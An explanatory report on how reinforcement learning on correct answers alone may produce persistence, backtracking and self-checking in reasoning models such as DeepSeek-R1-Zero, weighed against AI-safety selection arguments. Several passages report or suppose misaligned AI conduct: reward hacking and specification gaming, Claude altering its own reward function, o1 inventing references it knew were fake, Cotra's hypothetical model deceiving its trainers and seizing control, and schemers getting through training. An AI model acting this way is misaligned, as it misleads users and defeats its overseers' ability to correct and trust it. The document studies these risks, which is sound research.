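# Persistence, backtracking and self-checking in reasoning models trained only on correct answers

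## How models are trained on correct answers alone

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in early 2025, made these models widely known. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Several developers reported that models trained this way began to write longer attempts, check their own work and drop failing approaches, although nobody had directly rewarded these behaviours. Researchers disagree about how much of this the training produced. They also disagree about what it means, because some writers on AI safety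 had argued that training for outcomes favours systems that keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles.

### From predicted text to marked attempts

Every such model starts as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. It has not yet been trained on tasks or on people's preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A base model that receives a maths problem continues the text. The continuation is often a solution, but one small base model, asked about the angle between two lines, wrote that it was not sure what "the set of points" meant.

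A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. The model draws each token at random from its own predicted probabilities, so it writes a different chain of thought each time it attempts the same problem. Reinforcement learning depends on that variety, because when some attempts succeed and others fail, the training can favour whatever sets the successes apart. An automatic checker marks each attempt. For maths it compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for programming it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because models in long training runs tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem, which is usually called reward hacking.

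*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines zero RL as reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model, without prior supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. Its developers suspected that human-written solutions would hold the model back, partly because such solutions often omit the reflection and checking that went into them.

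DeepSeek trained its better-known model, DeepSeek-R1, differently. It had R1-Zero attempt several thousand problems and kept the attempts with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators and a second language model then rewrote the reasoning in a conversational first-person style. Guo and colleagues say they preferred examples whose reasoning included reflection and verification. DeepSeek trained the new model to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning, more imitation, and a further round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. So when DeepSeek-R1 writes that it had better check a result, it may be reproducing a pattern that its developers selected. Guo and colleagues write that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

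R1-Zero is therefore much better evidence of the effects of rewarding correct answers. But the "zero" means only that the model had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, including web pages that contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### One update, step by step

DeepSeek trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out. GRPO instead compares the model's attempts at the same question with one another.

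An update begins with a batch of questions. For R1-Zero the batch was 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each, which makes 512 attempts per step. The checker gives every attempt a reward *r*. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far that attempt did better or worse than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of attempts in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens more probable if they came from attempts with a positive advantage and less probable if they came from attempts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

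Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the 16 advantages sum to zero because each reward is measured from the group's mean.

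The same arithmetic for other groups of 16 looks like this:

| Correct attempts | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no signal |
| 1 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | no signal | none |

A lone success on a hard problem gets a strong push. The problem as a whole nevertheless teaches less than an evenly split one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update for one question equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average correct attempt and the average wrong one. (By "average" they mean the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make those attempts more likely.)

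If all 16 attempts at a question fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that in 44% of groups of eight, the attempts would either all fail or all succeed. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only questions with mixed results.

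Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful attempts. If a model never backtracks while sampling, the algorithm has no backtracking to reward.

The outcome-only version of GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Each token of a correct attempt gets +1.73, whether it belongs to the decisive line of algebra, a wrong turn that the model later abandoned or a pointless remark. Each token of a wrong attempt gets −0.58, even if it is part of a sound check. Shao and colleagues also tried process supervision, which scores each step separately but requires another model to judge the steps.

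Useful habits can still gain ground because credit adds up over many attempts. Say that three of the four correct attempts in the example include a check of the result, and that three of the twelve wrong ones do. Leaving aside differences in length and context, checking collects 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5. If instead one of the correct attempts and three of the wrong ones include a check, it is equally common on both sides and the total is zero. What the algorithm picks up is therefore an association between a habit and success. A check might earn its credit by catching errors. It might also earn it because a model tends to write checks when an attempt has already gone well and there is something tidy to check, and a single update cannot tell these apart. (Some versions of the loss formula also weight long and short attempts differently, which affects length for reasons of their own.)

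### What the reward leaves in

"Outcome-only" is a slightly loose description of R1-Zero's training, because the reward also had a format component of equal weight, which required the model to enclose its reasoning in designated tags. Once all sixteen attempts comply, this component raises every reward by the same amount and has no effect on the advantage, so it matters mainly while compliance is inconsistent. The fixed prompt template also described an assistant that first thinks through the reasoning and then gives the answer, so R1-Zero did not have to learn from the reward to write reasoning before answering. But the template included no instruction to check, reconsider or try another method, and Guo and colleagues say that they deliberately kept it minimal.

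Models can be trained without a format reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for everything else, and found that the prompt alone was enough to make a base model produce well-formatted responses most of the time. Zeng and colleagues also dropped the format reward, after finding that a strict version could harm training. When they penalised badly formatted answers with −1, Llama-3.1-8B's responses rapidly grew longer with no gain in accuracy, and training then collapsed. Longer responses are therefore not enough to show that a model is reasoning more.

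Developers also limit the length of each attempt. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 after that. An attempt that hits the limit before reaching an answer gives the checker nothing to mark, so persistence can earn a reward only if the model reaches an answer within the limit.

Training also depends on the choice of problems. DeepSeek's reasoning set held about 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically. On problems like these, stopping without an answer never earns the reward for correctness, which by itself favours carrying on. The difficulty of the problems matters too. Zeng and colleagues trained the same models, with the same reward rule, on easier and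 harder maths sets of about 8,000 problems each. The weak Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder, and on the hardest set it wrote more and more without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B, a stronger base model, gave shorter responses as it trained on the easiest set.

### Four behaviours and the words that signal them

Persistence means continuing to work on a problem after an attempt has failed or looks doubtful. Backtracking means abandoning a step or a line of work and resuming from an earlier point. Self-verification is a model's checking of its own intermediate or final result, and strategy switching is the replacement of one method of solution with a different one within the same attempt. All four fit into a few lines. Take a rectangle with a perimeter of 34 and a diagonal of 13, whose area the model has to find. An invented solution might run:

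> The two sides add up to 17. Say they are 7 and 10. Then their squares add up to 149, but for a diagonal of 13 they must add up to 169. So the sides aren't 7 and 10. Try 6 and 11, which also add up to 17. Their squares add up to 157, which is still too small. Guessing pairs is slow. Squaring the sum gives 289, which is 169 plus twice the area, so the area is 60. Sides of 5 and 12 fit, because they add up to 17, and 25 plus 144 is 169. The area is 60.

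Comparing 149 with 169 and testing 5 and 12 at the end are both self-verification. Dropping 7 and 10 and returning to the fact that the sides add up to 17 is backtracking. Moving from guessing to algebra is strategy switching. The passage as a whole shows persistence, because the model could have stopped at its first guess and answered 70. These behaviours can easily occur separately. A model that kept testing 7 and 10 for a page would be persistent without backtracking, and a model that got everything right the first time could still verify its answer.

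Published definitions of backtracking differ slightly. Gandhi and colleagues, whose scheme many later studies adopt, define it as explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error, which includes much strategy switching. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count discovering a failure and changing course as backtracking, and the checking step alone as verification. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses a looser definition that counts any return to an earlier stage to explore an alternative, even without an error. Rates of backtracking from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

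Many researchers skip the labelling and count reflection markers, words such as "wait" or "recheck" that usually signal reconsideration. Counting is easy to do and to reproduce, but a marker is only a proxy for the behaviour. "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 60 is right" contains a marker but no actual check. The rectangle solution does include a check, but it contains none of the seven example keywords that Zeng and colleagues list ("recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however").

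Both gaps matter in real training data. When Zeng and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-Math-7B, a small maths model, through zero RL, the keywords they tracked stayed rare throughout. But when they used a second language model, GPT-4o, to analyse the same responses, they found a clear rise in behaviours such as verification and backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar in a small Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle. Early on, the model wrote comments such as that 280 was too high. Later, it tried one combination after another until one worked, without writing any evaluation.

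The language-model reader also has weaknesses. Its instructions told it to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which encourages generous labelling. Zeng and colleagues also report the share of responses that contain a behaviour at least once, which can rise simply because responses get longer. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200. The behaviours probably did become more common, but the size of the increase is hard to trust.

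A response can be labelled as backtracking even when it checks its work badly, as in one example that Zeng and colleagues print. (They describe it as free of their keywords, though it contains "try again".) In a problem about seven integers, the model finds the correct value, 27, by sound algebra. It then makes a division error, checks whether the smallest and largest integers average 42 as the problem requires, and gets 23. It tries another pair, gets 27, and stops, although 27 is not 42 either. The final answer is right, so an outcome-only reward would give the response full marks and credit the sound algebra, the division error, the failed check and the muddled retry equally.

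## The selection argument and what it predicts

An outcome-only reward does not depend on how a model reaches its answer. This worried some writers on AI safety before reasoning models appeared. Their selection argument was that if training strengthens whatever leads to success, and persisting through obstacles leads to success, then training should produce systems that are hard to deter, even if nobody sets out to build them. These writers had much larger tasks in mind than maths problems, so it is unclear whether a model rechecking its algebra is even a small example of what they expected.

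### Wanting as something a system does

In 2023 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, stated the argument explicitly in terms of behaviour. Language models at the time were poor at long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and showed little behaviour that looked like wanting anything. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact, in reply to people who took the lack of wanting as evidence against predictions that AI systems would become agents. A long project in the real world brings repeated surprises, so a system can finish it only if it keeps returning to the same target by whatever route is still open, instead of switching to a new target at each surprise.

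In Soares's usage, an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from a wide range of starting conditions and despite many kinds of obstacles. He illustrates this with a blender, an example he credits to his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without knowing anything about its insides. Soares treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree. He counts chess programs as a limited case, because a strong program reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

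A more neutral name for the same thing is an outcome-robust disposition, a tendency to reach the same outcome across varied starting points and obstacles by switching methods when one fails. A ball in a bowl lacks this disposition because, although it ends up at the bottom from any starting point, it has only one way of getting there, and a lid over the bowl's lower half would stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares kept this usage in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the book's online companion, explains that an AI that "wants" things will behave as though it wants them, and may or may not have anything like human feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The behavioural definition partly answers this doubt, because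 anyone can test whether a system gets round obstacles without first settling whether it has preferences. But the word still leads readers to expect more than the definition implies. A person who wants something today will usually still want it next week, and will want it whoever is asking. The definition doesn't imply that either is true of a machine.

### From rewarded success to persistence

The argument itself runs roughly like this:

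1. Developers reward AI systems for succeeding at tasks, and they keep moving to harder tasks.
2. Hard tasks contain obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
3. On such tasks, a system that notices an obstacle and finds another way to the same outcome succeeds more often than one that gives up or drifts.
4. Training strengthens whatever the system did in its successful attempts.
5. So training for success on hard tasks tends to produce systems that keep steering toward outcomes past obstacles.

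The argument depends heavily on the claim about obstacles. Soares explains this claim with the example of a researcher doing biological experiments. A complete plan written in advance would need a branch for every possible result, including the rethinking each result would require, and would soon become impossibly large. Responding to the actual results as they arrive takes much less work, so any system that does such work well must be able to do this.

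None of the five steps depends on feelings or a particular mechanism. Two networks that write the same attempts earn the same rewards, whatever happens inside them. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the companion, Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with Deep Blue, the chess computer, which pursued checkmate without any human passion for the game. So pointing out that a language model only predicts tokens doesn't rebut the argument. But the argument also doesn't specify what training strengthens inside the network, so it can't be used to predict how the network will behave in new situations.

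Yudkowsky and Soares also do not claim that every useful task requires persistence. They allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much of it, if a simple drug turns out to be enough. They think cancer is more likely to demand a deep understanding of human biology, and that curing ageing would take a dogged and strategic system. Nevertheless, they see early signs of drive in o1, which worked around a fault in a security exercise although OpenAI had trained it on puzzles in general and not on hacking. Their fictional AI, Sable, also starts with maths problems, and *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* says its training left it with tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. So they expect practice on problems to instil something broader than a habit of rechecking sums, and training on maths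 is a fair place to look for it, even if only its beginnings appear there.

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different outcome from the one its trainers rewarded. Human ancestors pursued good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, which in their surroundings led to many descendants. But people later invented birth control, so they had evidently never been aiming at descendants as such. Similarly, a model trained on maths answers might come to pursue answers that pass its own checks, or solutions that look finished. On most training problems, these are also correct.

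Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described in 2022 how training on success might lead to something worse than stubbornness. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex, first to predict data, then to imitate people, and finally by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. The rewards come from human judgements and automated scores, and her *Appendices* state the claim for any mixture of the two. She largely assumes that Alex becomes a creative planner, because the company wants one and designs the tasks to produce one.

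In the next part of Cotra's story, Alex understands how people score it, and in some situations a deceptive answer scores better than an honest one. Training then selects for what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means doing whatever looks best to the people giving the rewards. Honesty can at best match this strategy's score, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that a lie would score better. Penalising the lies that people catch changes which lies score well, and penalising failed grabs for power similarly favours patience.

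Cotra concludes that such a system would eventually take control from humans if companies race ahead, this kind of training scales far enough, and companies take only obvious safety measures. She adopts these three assumptions for the sake of the analysis. Little of this carries over to zero RL on maths, because flattery has no effect on a rule that compares an answer with a reference, and a model doesn't need to understand its own training to get the answer right. But her starting point does carry over, namely that rewarding success on hard tasks pushes a model toward whatever skills success requires.

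### When retrying pays

Persistence does not always help, and a small calculation shows when it does. Suppose that a model gets a problem right on any single try with probability *p*. It checks each try, accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, and starts again after every rejection until it accepts something. In each round it accepts a right answer with probability *pa* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*b*, and otherwise it goes round again. Every round has the same odds, so the final accuracy is the share of acceptances that are right:

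accuracy = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this comes to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or 0.67. If *a* equals *b*, the model's check rejects right and wrong answers equally often, so accuracy stays at 0.4 however many times it retries. If *b* is larger than *a*, checking lowers accuracy.

Checking multiplies the odds of being right by *a*/*b*, which in the example raises them from 2:3 to 2:1. How often a model checks and how strict it is matter much less than whether its checks can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the final accuracy for three kinds of problem and three kinds of checker.

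| Accuracy of one try (p) | Useless checker (a = b) | a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | a = 0.9, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Retrying helps most when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. As *b* approaches zero, accuracy approaches 1 on any problem the model can sometimes solve, provided it has enough room to keep trying. For a fixed checker, the gain in accuracy is largest on problems of medium difficulty. With *a*/*b* = 3, the gain peaks at about 27 percentage points when *p* is near 0.37 and falls to about 6 points when *p* is 0.9.

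This last figure complicates the selection argument's prediction. As a model's first attempts improve, it has less to gain from checking them, so training on a fixed set of problems might first increase its checking and later reduce it. Training rewards correct answers rather than persistence itself, so a strong model checking less on easy problems is little evidence against the argument.

Length limits also matter. The model in the example needs 1.85 tries on average. If it has room for only two, and submits the second without checking it, its accuracy is 0.36 + 0.46 × 0.4, or 0.54, so one retry brings more than half of the possible gain. If it has room for only one, and will not submit an answer that its check has rejected, its accuracy is 0.36, which is lower than the 0.4 it would get without checking. The selection argument can therefore predict less persistence where attempts are short.

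The formula's least realistic assumption is that each new try is independent of the last. Suppose instead that the model solves half of its problems 80% of the time and can never solve the other half by its usual method. A single try still succeeds 40% of the time overall. But retrying with the same checker raises accuracy to 92% on the first half and leaves it at 0% on the second, for an average of 46% rather than the 67% the formula gives. More tries by the same method cannot help with the second half, but a different method might. On those problems, a reward for correct answers would favour changing means over repetition, and Soares's definition is about changing means.

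### Why rare behaviours stay rare

A behaviour that leads to correct answers must also appear during training before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. If it appears very rarely, reinforcement learning will strengthen it only a little, by an amount that can be roughly estimated.

Let *f* be the share of attempts that contain some behaviour, such as backtracking. Attempts with it succeed at rate p₁ and attempts without it at rate p₀, so the overall success rate is f·p₁ + (1 − f)·p₀. Now treat the choice between backtracking and not backtracking as a single adjustable quantity, the log-odds θ = ln(f / (1 − f)). A small change in θ changes *f* by f(1 − f) times as much. A plain policy gradient, the basic method from which GRPO descends, moves each quantity in proportion to its effect on expected reward, so it pushes θ in proportion to

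f(1 − f)(p₁ − p₀)

The formula includes *f* because the behaviour has to occur before it can be rewarded, and 1 − *f* because the algorithm compares attempts that have the behaviour with attempts that don't. If the behaviour raises the success rate by 0.3, the push is 0.048 when the behaviour appears in a fifth of attempts and 0.0003 when it appears in one attempt in a thousand. The push is 160 times as strong in the first case, although the behaviour is equally useful in both.

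GRPO's division by the standard deviation barely narrows this gap. If success rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the ratio falls only from 160 to about 157. In a batch of 512 attempts, the size used for R1-Zero, the common behaviour would appear about a hundred times, and the rare one would appear about once every two batches.

The disadvantage of starting rare also lasts. If the behaviour's benefit stays the same and the updates are small, a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of attempts takes about 155 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 20%. Nearly nine-tenths of that time is spent rising from 0.1% to 1%. The behaviour would therefore stay rare for a long time and then increase steeply, so a sudden rise in checking or backtracking is poor evidence that training created the behaviour at that moment.

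Real networks do not have a separate parameter that controls backtracking. Many behaviours share the same parameters, so a rare one can become more common because a related one does. Also, p₁ and p₀ should compare attempts that were equally likely to succeed up to the point where the model did or did not begin to check. Over a very large number of samples, the algorithm makes roughly this comparison, because attempts that were going just as well without a check receive the same credit, which cancels the credit the check did not deserve. This cancellation is imprecise when the behaviour is rare and each step uses a few hundred attempts.

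Even so, the formula makes the base model's habits crucial. If the base model already checks its work in a fifth of its attempts, selection can easily make checking more common, so an increase shows less about what selection can do.

### Does good advice amount to wanting?

Soon after Soares's argument appeared, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system may be very good at saying which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If it does equally well when asked about Y, its skill lies in working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and whoever writes the prompt supplies the target.

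Christiano accepted that agents built on language models already change their approach when they meet obstacles. But he denied that this was the kind of wanting that matters for AI risk, since arguments about risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. He thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two senses of "wanting".

One reply draws on Soares's point that a project's obstacles can't all be listed in advance. Advice given only at the start is of little use on a long project, so someone has to keep consulting the system as events unfold. The advice is then steering the project, so the advice has to be safe. Critics answered that a model could respond well at every consultation without caring how the project ends. One of them imagined a human reviewer who rates each hour of an AI's work by how promising it looks. The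 AI might learn to produce work that looks promising each hour, and a six-month project might succeed even though nothing in the AI aimed at the final result.

Another reply is that a want that comes from the prompt is still a want, whether or not people can see and control it. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it reduces Soares's claim to one Christiano had already accepted, and the dangerous part still has to be argued for separately. Christiano seems right about this. Selection can explain why a model gets past obstacles to reach a correct answer, but the person prompting it asked for a correct answer. That behaviour alone doesn't indicate that the model would pursue the answer against that person's wishes.

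In 2023, one critic of Soares found agents reassuring because people had written the prompts and programs that kept them on task, and could read their intermediate goals in plain text. He conceded that much of this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's power came from extensive reinforcement learning instead. That concession matters more now. Zero RL is a step toward such agents, because R1-Zero's prompt contained no instruction to try another method.

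A claim that a maths model has an outcome-robust disposition should specify which obstacles the model can overcome. A chess program, for example, plans well and beats nearly everyone, but it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. One commenter argued that if such a program counts as wanting to win, then we can't infer anything about real-world behaviour from wanting, and if it doesn't count, then long plans don't require wanting. This dilemma is much weaker once we specify that the program is robust to its opponent's moves but not to physical interference with the board.

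It also needs an outcome named in advance. Without one, someone can describe any system afterwards as having successfully pursued whatever it did, and that description predicts nothing.

### Does the reward become a goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued against the related assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. In his account, reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it, and this process doesn't require the network to represent reward or care about it.

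Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. His example is an agent that would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. In maths, such a model would prefer a blank answer marked correct to a correct answer marked wrong. Seeing a model recheck its algebra doesn't show whether it has this preference, because in ordinary training the correct answer and the reward come together. Turner's essay covers model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, the algorithm on which DeepSeek based GRPO, so it applies to zero RL.

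In a later essay, Turner distinguishes reward optimisation from specification gaming, in which a model meets a task's literal requirements in an unintended way, for instance by hard-coding the outputs that a program's tests expect. He regards nearly all observed "reward hacking" as specification gaming. As evidence he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could alter its own reward function and did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He also notes that researchers cannot yet reliably test why a model took an action. Even if a model mentions reward in its chain of thought, it might be using the word loosely or repeating something about AI from its training data.

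Turner has also withdrawn his original argument that a system early in reinforcement learning would know nothing about reward, so training would have no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. A language model has read a great deal about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so *f* in the formula above may be small for such thoughts, but it is not zero. He now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

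*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern rejected Turner's view, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this happens.

Soares's version of the selection argument is compatible with either outcome, because he expects a system to end up pursuing a mix of things that went along with reward in training. Cotra also considers that Alex might not care about reward, and concludes that most of the other motives it might have would still lead it to seek control. Christiano criticizes Soares, but thinks a system that earns high reward across many contexts is particularly likely to want reward or something that consistently accompanies it. Soares's critics disagree with one another on this point, as well as with him.

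On Turner's account, however, the computations that reward strengthens might be only a collection of small habits. A model might learn to substitute its answer back into the equation, and to return to the last sound line if the answer doesn't fit. On most maths problems these habits would look like the pursuit of a correct answer, but the model might stop pursuing one on a task where neither habit applied.

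### One training record, several explanations

In the behavioral selection model, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris ask which patterns of thought inside an AI would cause actions in training that lead those same patterns to survive into the deployed system. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three kinds of answer. A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer aims to get through training because influence after deployment would serve some other long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happen to fit the training tasks, such as agreeing with the user or hard-coding the expected outputs.

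At their best, all three behave identically in training, because the same behaviour earns the most reward, but they differ in new situations. According to the follow-up, a capable reward-seeker should find creative new ways to get what it seeks, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. Researchers can therefore distinguish the explanations only by observing behaviour under changed conditions, not by gathering better evidence of persistence on problems like those in training.

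The follow-up treats selection as useful for prediction but not as the whole explanation. It acknowledges that the model leaves out a great deal, most importantly the effects of an AI's own reflection and deliberation on its motivations, which might turn out to be the dominant cause.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. R1-Zero was never trained to be an assistant, but the idea extends to it naturally enough. People who solve problems in writing sometimes note that a result looks wrong and start again, and a network that can imitate them doesn't need to discover the practice through trial and error.

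Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which criticises the book's argument, likewise points out that models are trained on a vast amount of human writing at the start of their development. He thinks this makes human-like concepts more likely to structure their motivations, and he counts it among several ways AI training differs from natural selection. Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a closer comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. Both points weaken the analogy with human evolution, which gives Soares's and the book's arguments much of their intuitive appeal.

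Selection and pretraining are compatible explanations. The frequency formula suggests that pretraining largely determines which behaviours are common enough for the reward to act on, and the reward then determines which of those become more frequent. It is still unclear how much each contributed to the behaviour people observed.

### Five tests

Soares's definition is about what a system does, so evidence can in principle show whether a given system meets it. The five tests below are original to this report. They cover the parts of his definition, the selection argument's claims about training, and what is needed to answer Christiano's objection.

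1. The reward produced or strengthened the behaviour. The natural comparison is between the same model before and after reinforcement learning, preferably alongside a copy trained with a different reward. If the base model already backtracked just as often, the reward does not explain the backtracking.

2. The behaviour raises success. Preventing it should lower accuracy. A rising count of reflection markers cannot establish this.

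3. The behaviour responds to failure by changing means. It should be more common after a failed step than after a sound one, and what follows should differ from what failed. In the rectangle problem, dropping the guesses and turning to algebra meets this standard. Testing sides of 7 and 10 again does not.

4. The behaviour extends to obstacles unlike those met in training. For a model trained on maths answers, such an obstacle might be a broken tool or a missing file. A kludge that fits the training problems should do badly here, whereas a general disposition to reach the outcome should carry over at least in part.

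5. The behaviour holds toward the outcome beyond what the prompt asks. If a user changes the target or tells the model to stop, a system of the kind Christiano described will follow the new instruction. A system that keeps working toward the old outcome, and finds ways around the instruction to do so, has something closer to the wanting that arguments about risk require.

A model could easily pass the first three tests and still be just a good problem-solver that works on whatever people give it. That would confirm much of the selection argument, but not the part that frightens its proponents. Results will usually be a matter of degree, as Soares acknowledges, and a test is informative only if the task is hard enough that the model's first approach fails.

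Evidence that a model goes beyond its prompt is particularly easy to misread. Suppose a user asks for a quick guess and the model uses two thousand tokens to recheck a sum that was right the first time. It has done more than it was asked, but it has not overcome an obstacle, tried a new method or come any closer to the right answer. The rechecking is a habit that training has made hard to switch off. To show persistence toward an outcome, the model would have to change what it does when the instruction makes that outcome harder to reach.

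## What developers reported from their training runs

Most of what people know about these behaviours comes from the developers who trained the models on a scale that few outside researchers can afford. But the developers chose what to count and which responses to print, and some disclosed very little about the training itself.

### OpenAI's claims about o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* says that reinforcement learning taught o1 to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and "try a different approach when the current one isn't working". The system card (OpenAI, 2024) also says that the o1 models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

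The card's section on training lists public data, licensed data and datasets made in-house, and mentions large-scale reinforcement learning, but does not specify what earned a reward. OpenAI's description is consistent with rewarding correct final answers, rewarding each sound step, or first training the model to imitate examples of corrected mistakes. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside attempt to infer the training from the announcement, argues that any proposed procedure must be compatible with error correction and backtracking. All three procedures meet this requirement, so it does little to narrow the possibilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who tried to match DeepSeek's results at the Chinese company Kuaishou, complained in *SRPO* that the core training methods of the leading reasoning models remained largely undisclosed.

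The system card also contains a case in which o1 identified a problem but did not act on it. A user asked for papers on a technical topic. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it could not produce real references and must not invent any, but it included references in its answer anyway. OpenAI searched for the first one and could not find it.

OpenAI's 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes a more specific habit in o3, a successor to o1. On some programming problems, o3 wrote both a simple, slow program and a fast one, then compared their outputs. This is a good check because a program that tries every possibility is easy to get right, and its errors are unlikely to match those of a cleverer program, so a wrong fast program will seldom pass. The method fails if both programs rest on the same misreading of the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI can say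 whether training on correct answers alone produced the habit, because they don't know o3's reward.

### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on 512 graphics processors, which took about 198 hours and would cost roughly $202,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The main measure of progress was the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition for American high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its average response length on the training problems also rose from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

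The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 78% to 95%, and level 5 from about 55% to 90%. Checking and retrying should help most on hard problems, but better first attempts would also produce this pattern, because accuracy on the easy problems had little room to improve.

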